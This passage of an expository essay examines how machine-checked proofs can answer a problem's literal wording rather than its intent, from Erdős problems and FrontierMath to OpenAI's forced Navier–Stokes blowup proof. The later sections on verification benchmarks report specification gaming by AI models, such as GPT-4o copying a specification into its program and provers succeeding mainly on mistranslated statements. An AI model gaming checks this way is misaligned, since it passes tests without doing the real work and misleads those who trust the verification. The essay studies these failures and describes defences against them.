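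### The case for taking the text literally

One could object that a problem is whatever its text says. People who work from the database have only the text, and nobody can ask Erdős what he meant. If judges may revise a question after seeing an easy solution, a solver can never be sure what will count as success. This complaint also bears on the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. Literal solutions can also be useful. In the thread about Erdős-124, one participant argued that Aristotle had at least left the list with a higher proportion of interesting problems. Joseph Myers added that when the literal version of a question is too easy, people can often reformulate it to keep the original idea and remove the shortcut. After the 50 misses, Feng and colleagues planned to propose corrected statements for all the problems involved.

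This seems right but incomplete. Aristotle's proof settles a question that Erdős twice asked in print, and it would be odd to deny that because he may have meant another one. But someone has to notice the flaw, which took specialists considerable effort for Aletheia's solutions. The solver also can't claim to have settled the intended question. The simplest remedy is to mark the literal version as solved and list the corrected one separately.

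A correction is easier to trust if the evidence for it predates the solution. Erdős-75 meets this standard because of the 1982 paper, and Erdős-728 mostly meets it because the condition on b already appeared in 1975. Both versions of Erdős-124 come from Erdős himself, so both belong on the list.

### FrontierMath Erdős

An earlier experiment shows that questions of intent also come up when every solution is a formal proof. A Lean-based agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, from seven different problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts only four of the seven as unambiguously solved. The answer to another depends on the meaning of "density", which measures the share of whole numbers that a set contains. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower-density version is still open.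 For the other two problems, it settled some of the parts or only a variant.

Adamczewski and Bloom try to prevent this by choosing the questions carefully. Their benchmark, published by the research organization Epoch AI, has 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems on his site, and the main requirement was that a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians have given most of them a lot of attention over the past few decades, so a mistake in the wording is less likely to have gone unnoticed.

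For each conjecture, a model has to prove either the Lean statement or its negation, and comparator checks the result. The statements come from two sources:

- Fifty are from Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection. If the collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best.
- A program translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.

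If a problem was vague enough to allow several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. He and Adamczewski also removed a blank that a model could have filled with a circular answer. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value.

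Most of the protection against loopholes therefore depends on one expert's judgment of the problems before any model sees them. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that some of the problems may have surprisingly simple solutions, but they give no procedure for replacing or discounting a statement that turns out to be too easy. A proof that exploited a flaw in the Lean statement would count under the benchmark's rules. In July 2026, Epoch withdrew two problems from its other collection of open problems because the programs that checked solutions were unreliable.

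So far, solutions to unintended questions haven't been an issue. With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total. Bloom's summaries describe substantial results in all five cases, including a proof of the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees in graphs.

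Even a well-chosen question may have a formal statement that leaves out information mathematicians want. Erdős's first problem concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(n−1). He conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for every ε > 0 there are such sets with no member above ε2^n. The proof does not show how large n has to be, although Bloom thinks a little more work would probably fix this.

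On another problem, Erdős-126, Astra proved much more than the benchmark required. The problem concerns the primes that divide the sums of two different members of a set of n whole numbers. The conjecture was that the smallest possible number of such primes grows faster than log n. Astra found three proofs of much stronger bounds, the best of which is a constant times √n. The Lean statement covers only the conjecture, so readers would have to read the proof to find the better bound.

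## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026: the problem as written and the problem as understood

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. This is one of four statements whose proof counts as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Lean's kernel has accepted the proof. But many mathematicians had understood the problem to be about a fluid with no external force, and the proof doesn't settle that case. On 20 November, two mathematicians claimed to have settled it, but others have yet to check their work thoroughly.

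### Four acceptable answers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, and div u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The right side gives the causes: friction with the surrounding fluid (ν is the viscosity), differences in pressure, and an external force f, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Without friction (ν = 0), these become the Euler equations.

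Friction evens out differences in velocity, while the term (u·∇)u can sharpen them. The Clay problem, posed in 2000, is about whether friction always wins. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description. In the version with corrections, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), it asks for a proof of any one of these statements:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Force | Claim |
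|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Space in which everything repeats periodically | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth forever |
| D | Space in which everything repeats periodically | Any smooth force | The same |

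"Smooth" means derivatives of every order exist. The force must be smooth at all times, including the moment when the flow breaks down. In A and C, the starting flow and the force must also fade quickly at large distances, and a solution counts only if its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

Fefferman wrote that he wanted to give "reasonable leeway to solvers" while keeping the heart of the problem. Leaving out the force makes A and B easier to prove because there are fewer cases to cover, and allowing a force makes C and D easier because there are more examples to choose from.

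As a result, A and C can both be true. If flows can break down, but only when a force acts on them, one person could solve the problem by proving that smooth solutions always exist without a force, and another by proving that they sometimes don't exist with one. If some flow breaks down without a force, only C is true, because C allows a force of zero.

### From rest to infinite speed

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims both C and D. The accompanying paper of about 165 pages, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, proves that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region and a limited period, that sets a fluid at rest in motion. The flow is smooth until time t = 1, but its highest speed grows without limit as t approaches 1. Mathematicians call this blowup, or a singularity. The energy stays bounded throughout.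 The example depends entirely on the force, because without it the fluid would stay at rest.

OpenAI began the project on 1 September with an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It gave statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem for the Euler equations in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then gave that proof to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

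The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had announced their own blowup result for the Euler equations. Their result uses a smooth force and OpenAI's Euler result uses none, though accounts of that week disagree about which of the two used a force. Two of their companion papers, *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing* and, with Coiculescu, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, also use smooth forces. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into its products. OpenAI says it did not access their data but can't rule out that de-identified usage data helped improve its models.

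### Why the force has to be smooth

Without a condition on the force f, the problem would be trivial to answer. We could choose any incompressible flow that becomes infinitely fast at t = 1, put it into the equation, and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. Zhang (2024) calls the resulting equation trivial, and OpenAI makes the same point.

For example, a fluid could have velocity w(x)/(1 − t), where w(x) is a fixed swirling pattern. Its acceleration then includes the term w(x)/(1 − t)², and the force has to grow at the same rate. The velocity blows up only because the force becomes infinite at t = 1. Such a force isn't smooth, so Fefferman's conditions exclude it.

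A smooth force has a maximum strength, so on its own it can add only a limited amount of speed to a parcel of fluid before t = 1. It also hardly varies across a very small region. A blowup therefore requires the fluid's own motion to concentrate a limited amount of energy into less and less space.

### An infinite cascade of layers

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked for years on blowup with a force. Their method builds a flow out of infinitely many layers:

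1. Start with a smooth flow that doesn't blow up.
2. Add a second layer with much finer oscillations, which the motion of the first layer amplifies.
3. Add still finer layers, each amplified by the earlier ones, so that infinitely many have acted by the time of the blowup.
4. The combined flow doesn't satisfy the equations exactly, so let the force f make up the difference.

Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the total may not be smooth. The same thing happens in a simpler sum:

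sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + ...

Every term is smooth and half as large as the one before, so the sum is finite and continuous. But each term also oscillates four times as fast as the one before, so its steepest slope is twice as great. The sum has no slope at any point. A force like this is smooth only if its terms shrink faster than any power of the scale of their oscillations.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could not achieve this for the Euler equations. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes the force in their construction as having a first derivative but not necessarily a second. With Zheng, they extended the method to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with much weaker friction, but the force again had limited smoothness. In May 2026, Córdoba, Laín-Sanclemente and Martínez-Zoroa still needed a rough force for a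 two-dimensional relative of the Euler equations, in *Vorticity blow-up for the 2D incompressible non-homogeneous Euler equations*. Alpöge and Buckmaster overcame this obstacle for the Euler equations, with a great deal of help from AI.

### OpenAI's vortex

OpenAI's flow is built around a single vortex. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis, spins faster as it gets closer, and escapes along the axis. If τ = 1 − t is the time left before blowup, then near the center:

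- the radius of the vortex shrinks like τ^(1/2)
- its height shrinks slightly more slowly, like τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100
- its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h).

The energy is roughly the volume times the square of the speed, so it shrinks like τ^(1/2−3h). If h = 0.005 and we ignore constant factors, the speed grows about 1,070 times as τ falls from 1 to a millionth, while the energy of the core falls to about 0.1% of its original value. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy.

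The core needs no force to leading order. But in the ring around it, where the vortex joins a slower outer flow, the vortex alone would require a force that becomes infinite at t = 1.

The proof therefore adds rapidly oscillating pulses to the ring. Their velocities average to zero around the axis, but they still carry spin outward, because fluid moving outward spins slightly faster than average and fluid moving inward spins slightly slower. This transport cancels the infinite part of the force. An exponentially small external force starts each pulse, the vortex makes it grow, and viscosity eventually damps it. An infinite series of smaller corrections then leaves a force that is smooth even at t = 1.

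The pulses occur on finer and finer scales as the blowup approaches, much like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, as did Alpöge and Buckmaster.

### Is the force a loophole?

Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description and is the best authority on what it means, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Judging solutions to Erdős's problems, by contrast, often requires guessing what he had in mind. Fefferman's description explicitly mentions the force and sets conditions that exclude the trivial witness. The prize rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) also provide for a Navier–Stokes solution "in either direction", so a proof of breakdown counts as much as a proof that solutions always stay smooth.

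The objection is that the result doesn't answer the question most experts cared about. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, an Israeli newspaper report from November, explains that mathematicians disputed the result because OpenAI had designed the force specifically to cause the breakdown. For them, the central question is whether the equations can break down without a force. In an informal description of the problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute asks for a proof that the equations have a unique solution, which doesn't allow for breakdown with or without a force.

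Fefferman's reasons for leaving out walls lend the objection some support. Blowup results already existed for the Euler equations in a cylinder, but he told Quanta that a singularity there may come from the fluid's interaction with the boundary, whereas without a boundary "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". One could say something similar about a force, since it lets us keep intervening until the moment of blowup instead of only choosing the starting flow.

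OpenAI's force has to keep acting until the blow-up. If it stopped at t = 0.9, the flow at that moment would be smooth and would go on to blow up without any force. We could then use that flow as the starting flow, and statement A would be false. OpenAI's proof therefore can't be converted into an unforced one by waiting for the force to end.

Earlier theorems also show that removing the force is a substantial problem, because they rule out the most obvious way to get an unforced blowup. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, point out that Nečas, Růžička and Šverák ruled out a large class of unforced flows that keep exactly the same shape as they shrink to a point. OpenAI's vortex doesn't contradict this theorem, because it keeps its shape only approximately and its height and radius shrink at different rates.

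A force that causes breakdown can be small in total, but it still needs a carefully designed shape. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) show in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* that if the fluid starts at rest, an arbitrarily small change to any smooth force can cause a breakdown, provided we measure the change coarsely enough. They do this by inserting a tiny copy of OpenAI's blowup. If we make the copy 10,000 times smaller, its force is 10^12 times as strong, but it acts on a much smaller region and for only a hundred-millionth of the time. Measured by its root-mean-square size over space, added up over time, the force falls to a hundredth of its original size. The result fails for measures that give enough weight to how sharply the force varies.

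Allowing a force looks like a legitimate variant of the problem rather than a loophole, because it was part of the question from the start and the obvious shortcut doesn't work. Specialists had tried for years to do what OpenAI did. The result is weaker than unforced blowup, since any example without a force would also prove statement C. But it is still surprising that a limited force can drive a fluid to unlimited speed despite friction. Córdoba told Quanta that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity.

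The official description once contained a gap that looks much more like a loophole. For the periodic case, it originally required the velocity and the force to repeat in space, but not the pressure. Suppose the whole fluid moves in one direction at speed 1/(1 − t) − 1, and the pressure is −x/(1 − t)², where x is the distance in that direction. This flow starts from rest, has no external force, satisfies the equations, and becomes infinitely fast at t = 1. It doesn't prove D, because a fluid that stays at rest is also a solution. But it would be a trivial solution if the problem asked only for a periodic flow that blows up. A correction at the end of Fefferman's text now excludes this flow by requiring the pressure to repeat as well.

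### What the Lean check settles

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public collection of Lean files, contains proofs of C and D for every positive viscosity and instructions for checking them with comparator. Being able to check the proof without relying on OpenAI matters because the paper is so long. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News in September that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

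People still have to confirm that the formal statements match Fefferman's text. Earlier attempts to write this problem in Lean show how the two can differ. In the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2025), Kim Morrison pointed out a problem with a version whose final statement was that, for a given `problem`, a smooth solution either exists or breaks down. Because `problem` already includes the starting flow, we can choose a fluid at rest with no force, for which a smooth solution obviously exists, and prove that instance without learning anything about other flows.

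Someone later claimed a solution based on a statement from the same project. In the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2026), Tomas Skrivan remembered the files as mostly AI-generated and thought the statement was wrong. One of his concerns was that each solution came with a time T that had to be a real number, and therefore finite. The problem asks for much more than a solution that lasts only until some finite time, and mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time.

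A formal statement of C or D can go wrong if its definition of a solution is too strict, which makes it easier to prove that no solution exists, or if its conditions on the force are too loose, which may allow the trivial witness again. Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. In Lean, a velocity field has a divergence of zero wherever it has no derivative, so a formal statement needs a separate condition that the field is smooth.

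Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, part of its Formal Conjectures collection, includes this condition and the correction about pressure. It states all four of Fefferman's alternatives, which gives people a separate version to compare with OpenAI's.

No version of the formal statement can show whether C was the right question to ask. Some mathematicians would not be satisfied by A or its opposite either. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) describes another emphasis, associated with Olga Ladyzhenskaya, on whether the equations determine a single future for the fluid. A proof of blowup doesn't settle this, because a flow that develops a singularity might still have only one possible continuation, or it might have several.

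Lean also can't measure how much people learn from a proof. An informal description of the problem, reproduced by Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Navier-Stokes Equation*, explains that mathematicians want a proof because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao used this problem to illustrate how AI could damage a field. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he described a company that runs the whole search in private, so that the problem is technically solved but mathematics gains almost nothing. OpenAI's result isn't as bad as Tao's scenario, because the company published its proof and an explanation of the physics, but it released only an outline of how its agents found the proof.

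### After the announcement

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have since written a more readable version of the proof. Part I, from September, explains the vortex in about 180 pages, which is longer than OpenAI's entire paper. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026), from November, adds the pulses and completes the argument. Lei and Ren claim no original contribution apart from a new way to explain one step, but their account is valuable evidence that specialists can follow the proof and reconstruct it. They call OpenAI's work "a major advance" on the Millennium problem.

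The Clay Institute doesn't appear to have said whether it considers the problem solved. Its rules require at least two years to pass after publication in a recognized outlet, so it can't award a prize before September 2028. The solution must also have won general acceptance and have "satisfactorily answered the questions raised by the Problem's official description". The last condition favors OpenAI's reading because it refers to the official description, but "satisfactorily" leaves some room for judgment. The institute alone decides whether a solution meets these conditions. OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize.

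Mathematicians have been removing the force from related results. In early September, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that blowup with a smooth force was widely expected to be possible, and that it should be possible even without a force. By October, a paper had appeared on unforced blowup for the porous medium equation, one of the simpler systems that Alpöge and Buckmaster had first treated with a force.

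Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports two further results, both produced with heavy use of AI. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have written a readable proof of blowup for the unforced Euler equations, with a Lean version. Alpöge and Buckmaster also claim blowup for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations. Tao lists the results in order of how well people have digested them, and the Navier–Stokes proof comes after the Euler one. Globes reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster released it before they had finished editing it, because they were afraid that others would publish first. (Hours earlier, Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and at least four mathematicians have successfully run its computer check. If it holds up, the first of Littlewood's two cases is the true one.)

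If the unforced Navier–Stokes proof is correct, a smooth flow can break down without any external force, so statement C holds even with zero force and statement A is false. The unforced question remains unsettled until other mathematicians have checked that proof. So far, C and D are the only statements on Fefferman's list with a proof verified in Lean.

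## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to test a prover's answer

A proof checker could certify the answer in all eight cases, from Siegel's theorem to the Navier–Stokes proof, because each answer fits some precise statement. The cases differ widely in what the asker still lacked.

| Case | What people wanted | What they got | What a checker certifies | What was missing | Could a mechanical test show it? | What the result is still worth |
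|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel | Complete lists of fields by class number | A bound with an unknown constant | Some constant works | The constant | Yes, by requiring a numeral | How fast class numbers grow, and many later theorems |
| Littlewood | Where π(x) overtakes li(x) | Proof that it does | It happens infinitely often | A limit on the search | Yes, by requiring a numeral | It refuted a pattern that all the data supported |
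| Graph minors | A fast test for knotless graphs | Proof that one exists | Some fast program is right | The program | Yes, by requiring the program | A deep theorem about all graphs |
| Prime formulas | A way to find the nth prime | An exact formula | The formula is right | Any saving over a search | Yes, by timing it against a sieve | Usually little |
| Blanks in Lean | A number or a set | The question's own condition | The answer meets the condition | New information | Partly, with a list of allowed constants | Nothing, or a proof of existence |
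| Extracted root-finder | Roots of polynomials | A program | The program is right | A usable running time | Yes, by running it | An algorithm that others could speed up |
| Erdős problems | An answer to what Erdős meant | An answer to what the text says | The text as formalized | A condition or convention | Only for simple slips | A reason to correct the text, and sometimes a theorem |
| Navier–Stokes | For many experts, breakdown without a force | Breakdown with a smooth force | Statements C and D | The unforced case | No | A major theorem |

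### Three kinds of gap

The answers from Siegel, Littlewood, the graph minor theorem and the extracted root-finder carry too little information.

The prime formulas and the circular answers in Lean restate the question. The Erdős and Navier–Stokes answers depend on a case that the wording allows but that the asker, or much of the audience, didn't have in mind.

Each kind of gap calls for a different response. If an answer carries too little information, we can keep the theorem and ask for a more informative answer. If it repeats the question, we should reject it. If it uses an unintended case, the question probably needs correcting, and the solver may deserve credit for solving the original version.

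### Would the same proof work for another question?

One way to judge an answer's value is to check how much of its proof depends on the subject. The set {x | x² = 4} answers "find all x with x² = 4", but we learn nothing about squares from its one-line proof because the proof uses no facts about them. The same proof answers every other find-all problem once we change the condition.

Siegel's proof relies heavily on specific facts about L-functions, and its conclusion rules out something that could have been true, such as the existence of infinitely many fields with class number 1. Mathematicians could build on the result without knowing the constant. An explicit bound can also come later, as it did for both Littlewood's theorem and Siegel's. By contrast, someone who has {x | x² = 4} and wants {−2, 2} still has to do all the work of solving the equation.

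So an answer with too little information often still proves an important theorem, while an answer that repeats the question usually contributes nothing. Both patterns have exceptions. The proof that some algorithm decides the Riemann hypothesis gives too little information, but it is worthless because the same proof works for any yes-or-no question. Willans's formula for the nth prime is little more than a search, but it relies on two facts about primes, Wilson's test and the fact that the nth prime is at most 2^n. If we replace these with a test for another property and a suitable limit, the formula gives the nth number with that property.

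Answers to unintended cases vary widely in mathematical value. We learn nothing about factorials from the solution a = b = n to Erdős-728, but the forced Navier–Stokes blowup required a construction that specialists had sought for years.

### Six checks

These checks are roughly in order of cost. The last one uses the scarcest resource, an expert's time.

1. Decide what you would do with the answer. You might want to stop a search, run a program, or use the result in another proof. It's best to write this down before seeing the answer.
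2. Read the logical form. Find each "there is" and see what the object has to do. If it must work in infinitely many cases, the proof may give no way to find it.
3. Inspect the witness. It could be a numeral, a program, an object obtained by classical choice, or a copy of the condition.
4. Try to evaluate it, first on a small case and then at the size you need.
5. Look for a degenerate case. Try zero, the empty set and equal parameters, and check whether the hypotheses can all be true together.
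6. Ask an expert what the question was for.

The fifth check matters most when a prover solves something that should have been too hard for it. Lin and colleagues checked the Lean statements that their 4-billion-parameter prover had proved, and detected mistranslations in 9.6% of those from MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, 75% of those from the 2024 AIME and 87.5% of those from the 2025 AIME. The AIME percentages rest on few proofs, since the prover solved under a fifth of the AIME statements. But the pattern makes sense, because if a prover can rarely solve the real problem, most of its successes will come from statements that a mistake has made easier.

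### An invented example: correcting two errors

Suppose a team that builds satellite radio links asks a prover whether 64-bit messages can be encoded as 86-bit codewords so that the receiver can correct any two flipped bits. This works if the codewords for any two different messages differ in at least five places, because a codeword with two flipped bits is then two places away from the original and at least three from every other codeword.

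The formal statement is that there is a function from 64-bit messages to 86-bit words with this property. The prover returns a proof, and Lean accepts it. The proof picks codewords one at a time. Each pick rules out the 2,229,637 words that differ from it in at most four places, including itself. There are about 7.7 × 10^25 words of 86 bits, so we can pick at least 3.4 × 10^19 codewords before running out. The team needs only 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19.

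Now apply the six checks:

1. The team wants to build a chip, so it needs a way to encode messages and a way to decode them. If it only wanted to know whether 86 bits leave enough room, the answer would be yes and it could stop here.
2. The statement has the form "there is a function such that, for every pair of messages, ...". There are finitely many messages, so a table could list the whole function. But nothing in the statement requires a short program.
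3. The proof uses classical choice to pick each codeword, so it names no particular one. We can fix this by always picking the first available word in numerical order.
4. The first two codewords are then easy to find. They are all zeros, and 81 zeros followed by five ones. But the full table has 2^64 entries. Picking a billion a second would take 585 years, and storing them would take about 200 million terabytes.
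5. The limit of 86 bits turns out to be essential. Without it, the solver could repeat every bit five times and use 320 bits. With it, this shortcut fails.
6. A coding theorist would point out that the team doesn't need the new proof. A BCH code, a standard type from around 1960, needs only 14 extra bits, for a total of 78, and is easy to build into a chip. The theorist would also ask how the errors arise. If interference tends to flip several bits in a row, correcting any two isn't enough, and the team has asked the wrong question.

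The theorem is correct and settles whether 86 bits are enough. For building the chip, it carries too little information.

### Writing the demand into the statement

The team could have avoided most of this by asking for more in the formal statement. There are four common ways to do so.

It can require an explicit constant, as Kimura did by writing his bounds on class numbers as numerals. The 86-bit limit already does this here.

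It can require the solver to supply `encode` and `decode` as executable functions and prove that decoding an encoded message with up to two flipped bits always returns the original message.

A bound on running time is harder to state, because an ordinary Lean function doesn't come with a count of its steps. For a chip, the team could ask for a circuit written out in full and limit the number of gates, where each gate combines at most two bits. A limit of 1,000 gates for encoding and 50,000 for decoding would be reasonable. With the BCH code, each of the 14 extra bits depends on at most 64 message bits, so encoding takes at most 14 × 63 = 882 gates. There are 3,082 ways to flip at most two of the 78 bits, and each leaves a different 14-bit pattern. A circuit with about 46,000 gates can recognize all these patterns and undo the errors.

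Finally, the statement can come with a list of allowed constants. This suits answers that are formulas or sets better than it suits circuits.

### Where a stronger statement fails

A new requirement may have its own loophole. Suppose the team asks for functions that run but sets no limit on the number of gates. The solver can write a decoder that goes through the 2^64 possible messages until it finds one whose codeword differs from the received word in at most two places. This decoder is computable and correct, but at a billion messages a second it takes 585 years in the worst case.

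Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, face a similar problem with formulas. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 mostly unsolved problems, and many require a closed form for a number that people can so far only approximate. An answer may use fractions, π, logarithms and many special functions, but not integrals, infinite series or limits. A program accepts an answer if it matches a reference value to as many as 20 digits.

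Since fractions are allowed, a solver could calculate the number to 20 digits and submit those digits as a fraction, using only operations on the list. The rules forbid presenting an approximation as an exact value, and the prompt shows at most five significant figures, but a solver can calculate more. So Wang and colleagues also have a language model look for hard-coded constants.

Sometimes nobody can meet the stronger requirement. A benchmark that required an explicit constant would have given Siegel no credit for ninety years, and one that required a fast test for knotless graphs would still have no accepted answer. FrontierMath: Open Problems requires objects that a program can check, and Adamczewski and Bloom report its estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of that kind. It seems better to pose the weak and strong versions separately, so a solver can get credit for proving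 that an object exists without claiming to have found it.

A detailed requirement can also reveal the answer. If the team asks for a code with exactly 14 extra bits, anyone who knows the subject will think of BCH codes. Asking for at most 86 bits in total reveals less and still excludes the repetition code.

### Specifications that contain the program

Benchmarks for verified software have the same problem. In these benchmarks, a model writes a program and proves that it satisfies a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. If the specification already contains a way to calculate the result, the model can copy that method into its program.

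*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 161 programming tasks in Lean. One task is to decide whether a list reads the same backwards and has a sum of at most w. If the specification requires the result to be true exactly when both conditions hold, a model can paste the two conditions in as its program. GPT-4o did this, and its proof took a few trivial steps. When Thakur and colleagues split the specification into four separate implications, GPT-4o wrote its own program, which compared the list with its reverse, but failed to prove it correct.

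They wrote all their specifications this way, as logical conditions that Lean can't simply evaluate. The Fibonacci specification uses three rules, rather than a function, to define when a number counts as the nth Fibonacci number: the 0th is 0, the 1st is 1, and the sum of two consecutive Fibonacci numbers is the next one.

In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) call this remedy incomplete because anyone can read the usual program directly from the three rules. No remedy is possible for some tasks. The MD5 checksum, for example, is defined by a particular calculation, so any specification has to describe that calculation. Thakur and colleagues left MD5 out, partly because they couldn't find a suitable Lean library.

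Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, also say that they wrote the specifications for their 189 tasks so that a model can't use them directly as programs. But Gloeckle and colleagues found that such copying was common in these tasks. In one task, the program has to count the numbers in a list that are below a threshold. The specification in effect requires the result to equal an expression that counts them, and the model's program returned that expression.

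Gloeckle and colleagues therefore stopped trying to hide the calculation and instead required programs that change stored values step by step in loops. They had a language model reject programs that merely wrapped a ready-made calculation. GPT-5's success rate on VERINA fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. They reviewed programs by hand and found that those that passed were in the required style.

Making a specification harder to copy also makes it easier to get wrong. CLEVER's annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) nevertheless found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Fifteen of them use "P and Q" where they should use "if P then Q". For example, "for every i, i is a position in the list and the entry there is positive" is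 false for every list, because some i is always too large. No program can satisfy a specification that requires this. Two more tasks depend on open conjectures, one about the Collatz sequence and one about prime Fibonacci numbers.

Errors like these can also let a proof succeed without showing anything useful. In CLEVER, models write their own specification and prove that it accepts exactly the same programs as the official one. If no program can satisfy either specification, the two are trivially equivalent, and Lean accepts the proof. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. Other flawed specifications were too weak, so a correct proof could certify a program without showing that it did what the task required. Claude Opus 4.6 certified programs against 34 flawed specifications, and GPT-5.4 against 33.

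### Automatic tests for triviality

One mechanical test is whether Lean can prove a statement automatically. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, runs six of Lean's automatic tactics on each statement, for 10 to 30 seconds each, and calls the statement trivial if any of them succeeds. The result depends on how the statement is written, because a tactic may prove one version of a theorem in seconds but need ten times the limit for another. It also depends on which facts are built into the tactics. One of them has a shortcut for the irrationality of √2, so Porto doesn't use it on statements about irrational numbers.

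If we first substitute the proposed answer into the problem, this test should catch {x | x² = 4}. It would probably miss `sInf Property` in the AIME problem, because a tactic would still have to find a suitable triangle. It would also flag good answers to easy questions, such as 2 for the remainder when 2^100 is divided by 7.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, test for contradictory hypotheses by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other and so imply everything. They added this test after a language model approved a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals even though its hypotheses could not all be true.

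### Language models as judges

Many systems rely on a language model to decide whether a formal statement matches the original question. *Magenta* (2026) calls the resulting guarantee "soft" for this reason, and assumes that judging a match is easier than writing the statement.

Mei and Douglas compared such judges on statements people had already marked right or wrong. The table shows how many of the statements each method accepted were wrong.

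| Method | Special functions | Graduate problems | Undergraduate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 72 of 232 | 24 of 261 | 44 of 206 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 of 178 | 10 of 227 | 26 of 176 |
| Language models plus mechanical checks | 5 of 105 | 3 of 154 | 14 of 153 |

The combined method accepts fewer incorrect statements but rejects many more correct ones. On special functions, it rejected 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5 alone.

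In *ProofPatch* (2026), a language-model judge was right about 84.5% of statements overall. But on graduate-level mathematics, it flagged 78 of 143 statements as unfaithful, only 40 of them correctly. Checks using evidence from Lean's kernel, such as a proof that a statement is false, flagged eight, seven of them correctly.

Models are better at finding flaws in a statement when they have to work with it instead of only reading it. Sosso and colleagues' agents tried to prove that their own specifications were equivalent to the official ones, so they could point to an input where the two disagreed. GPT-5.4 flagged the official version as wrong in 76 of the 81 tasks with a flawed specification or helper definition. It also flagged 8 of the 80 sound tasks, in several cases because it had read an ambiguous description differently.

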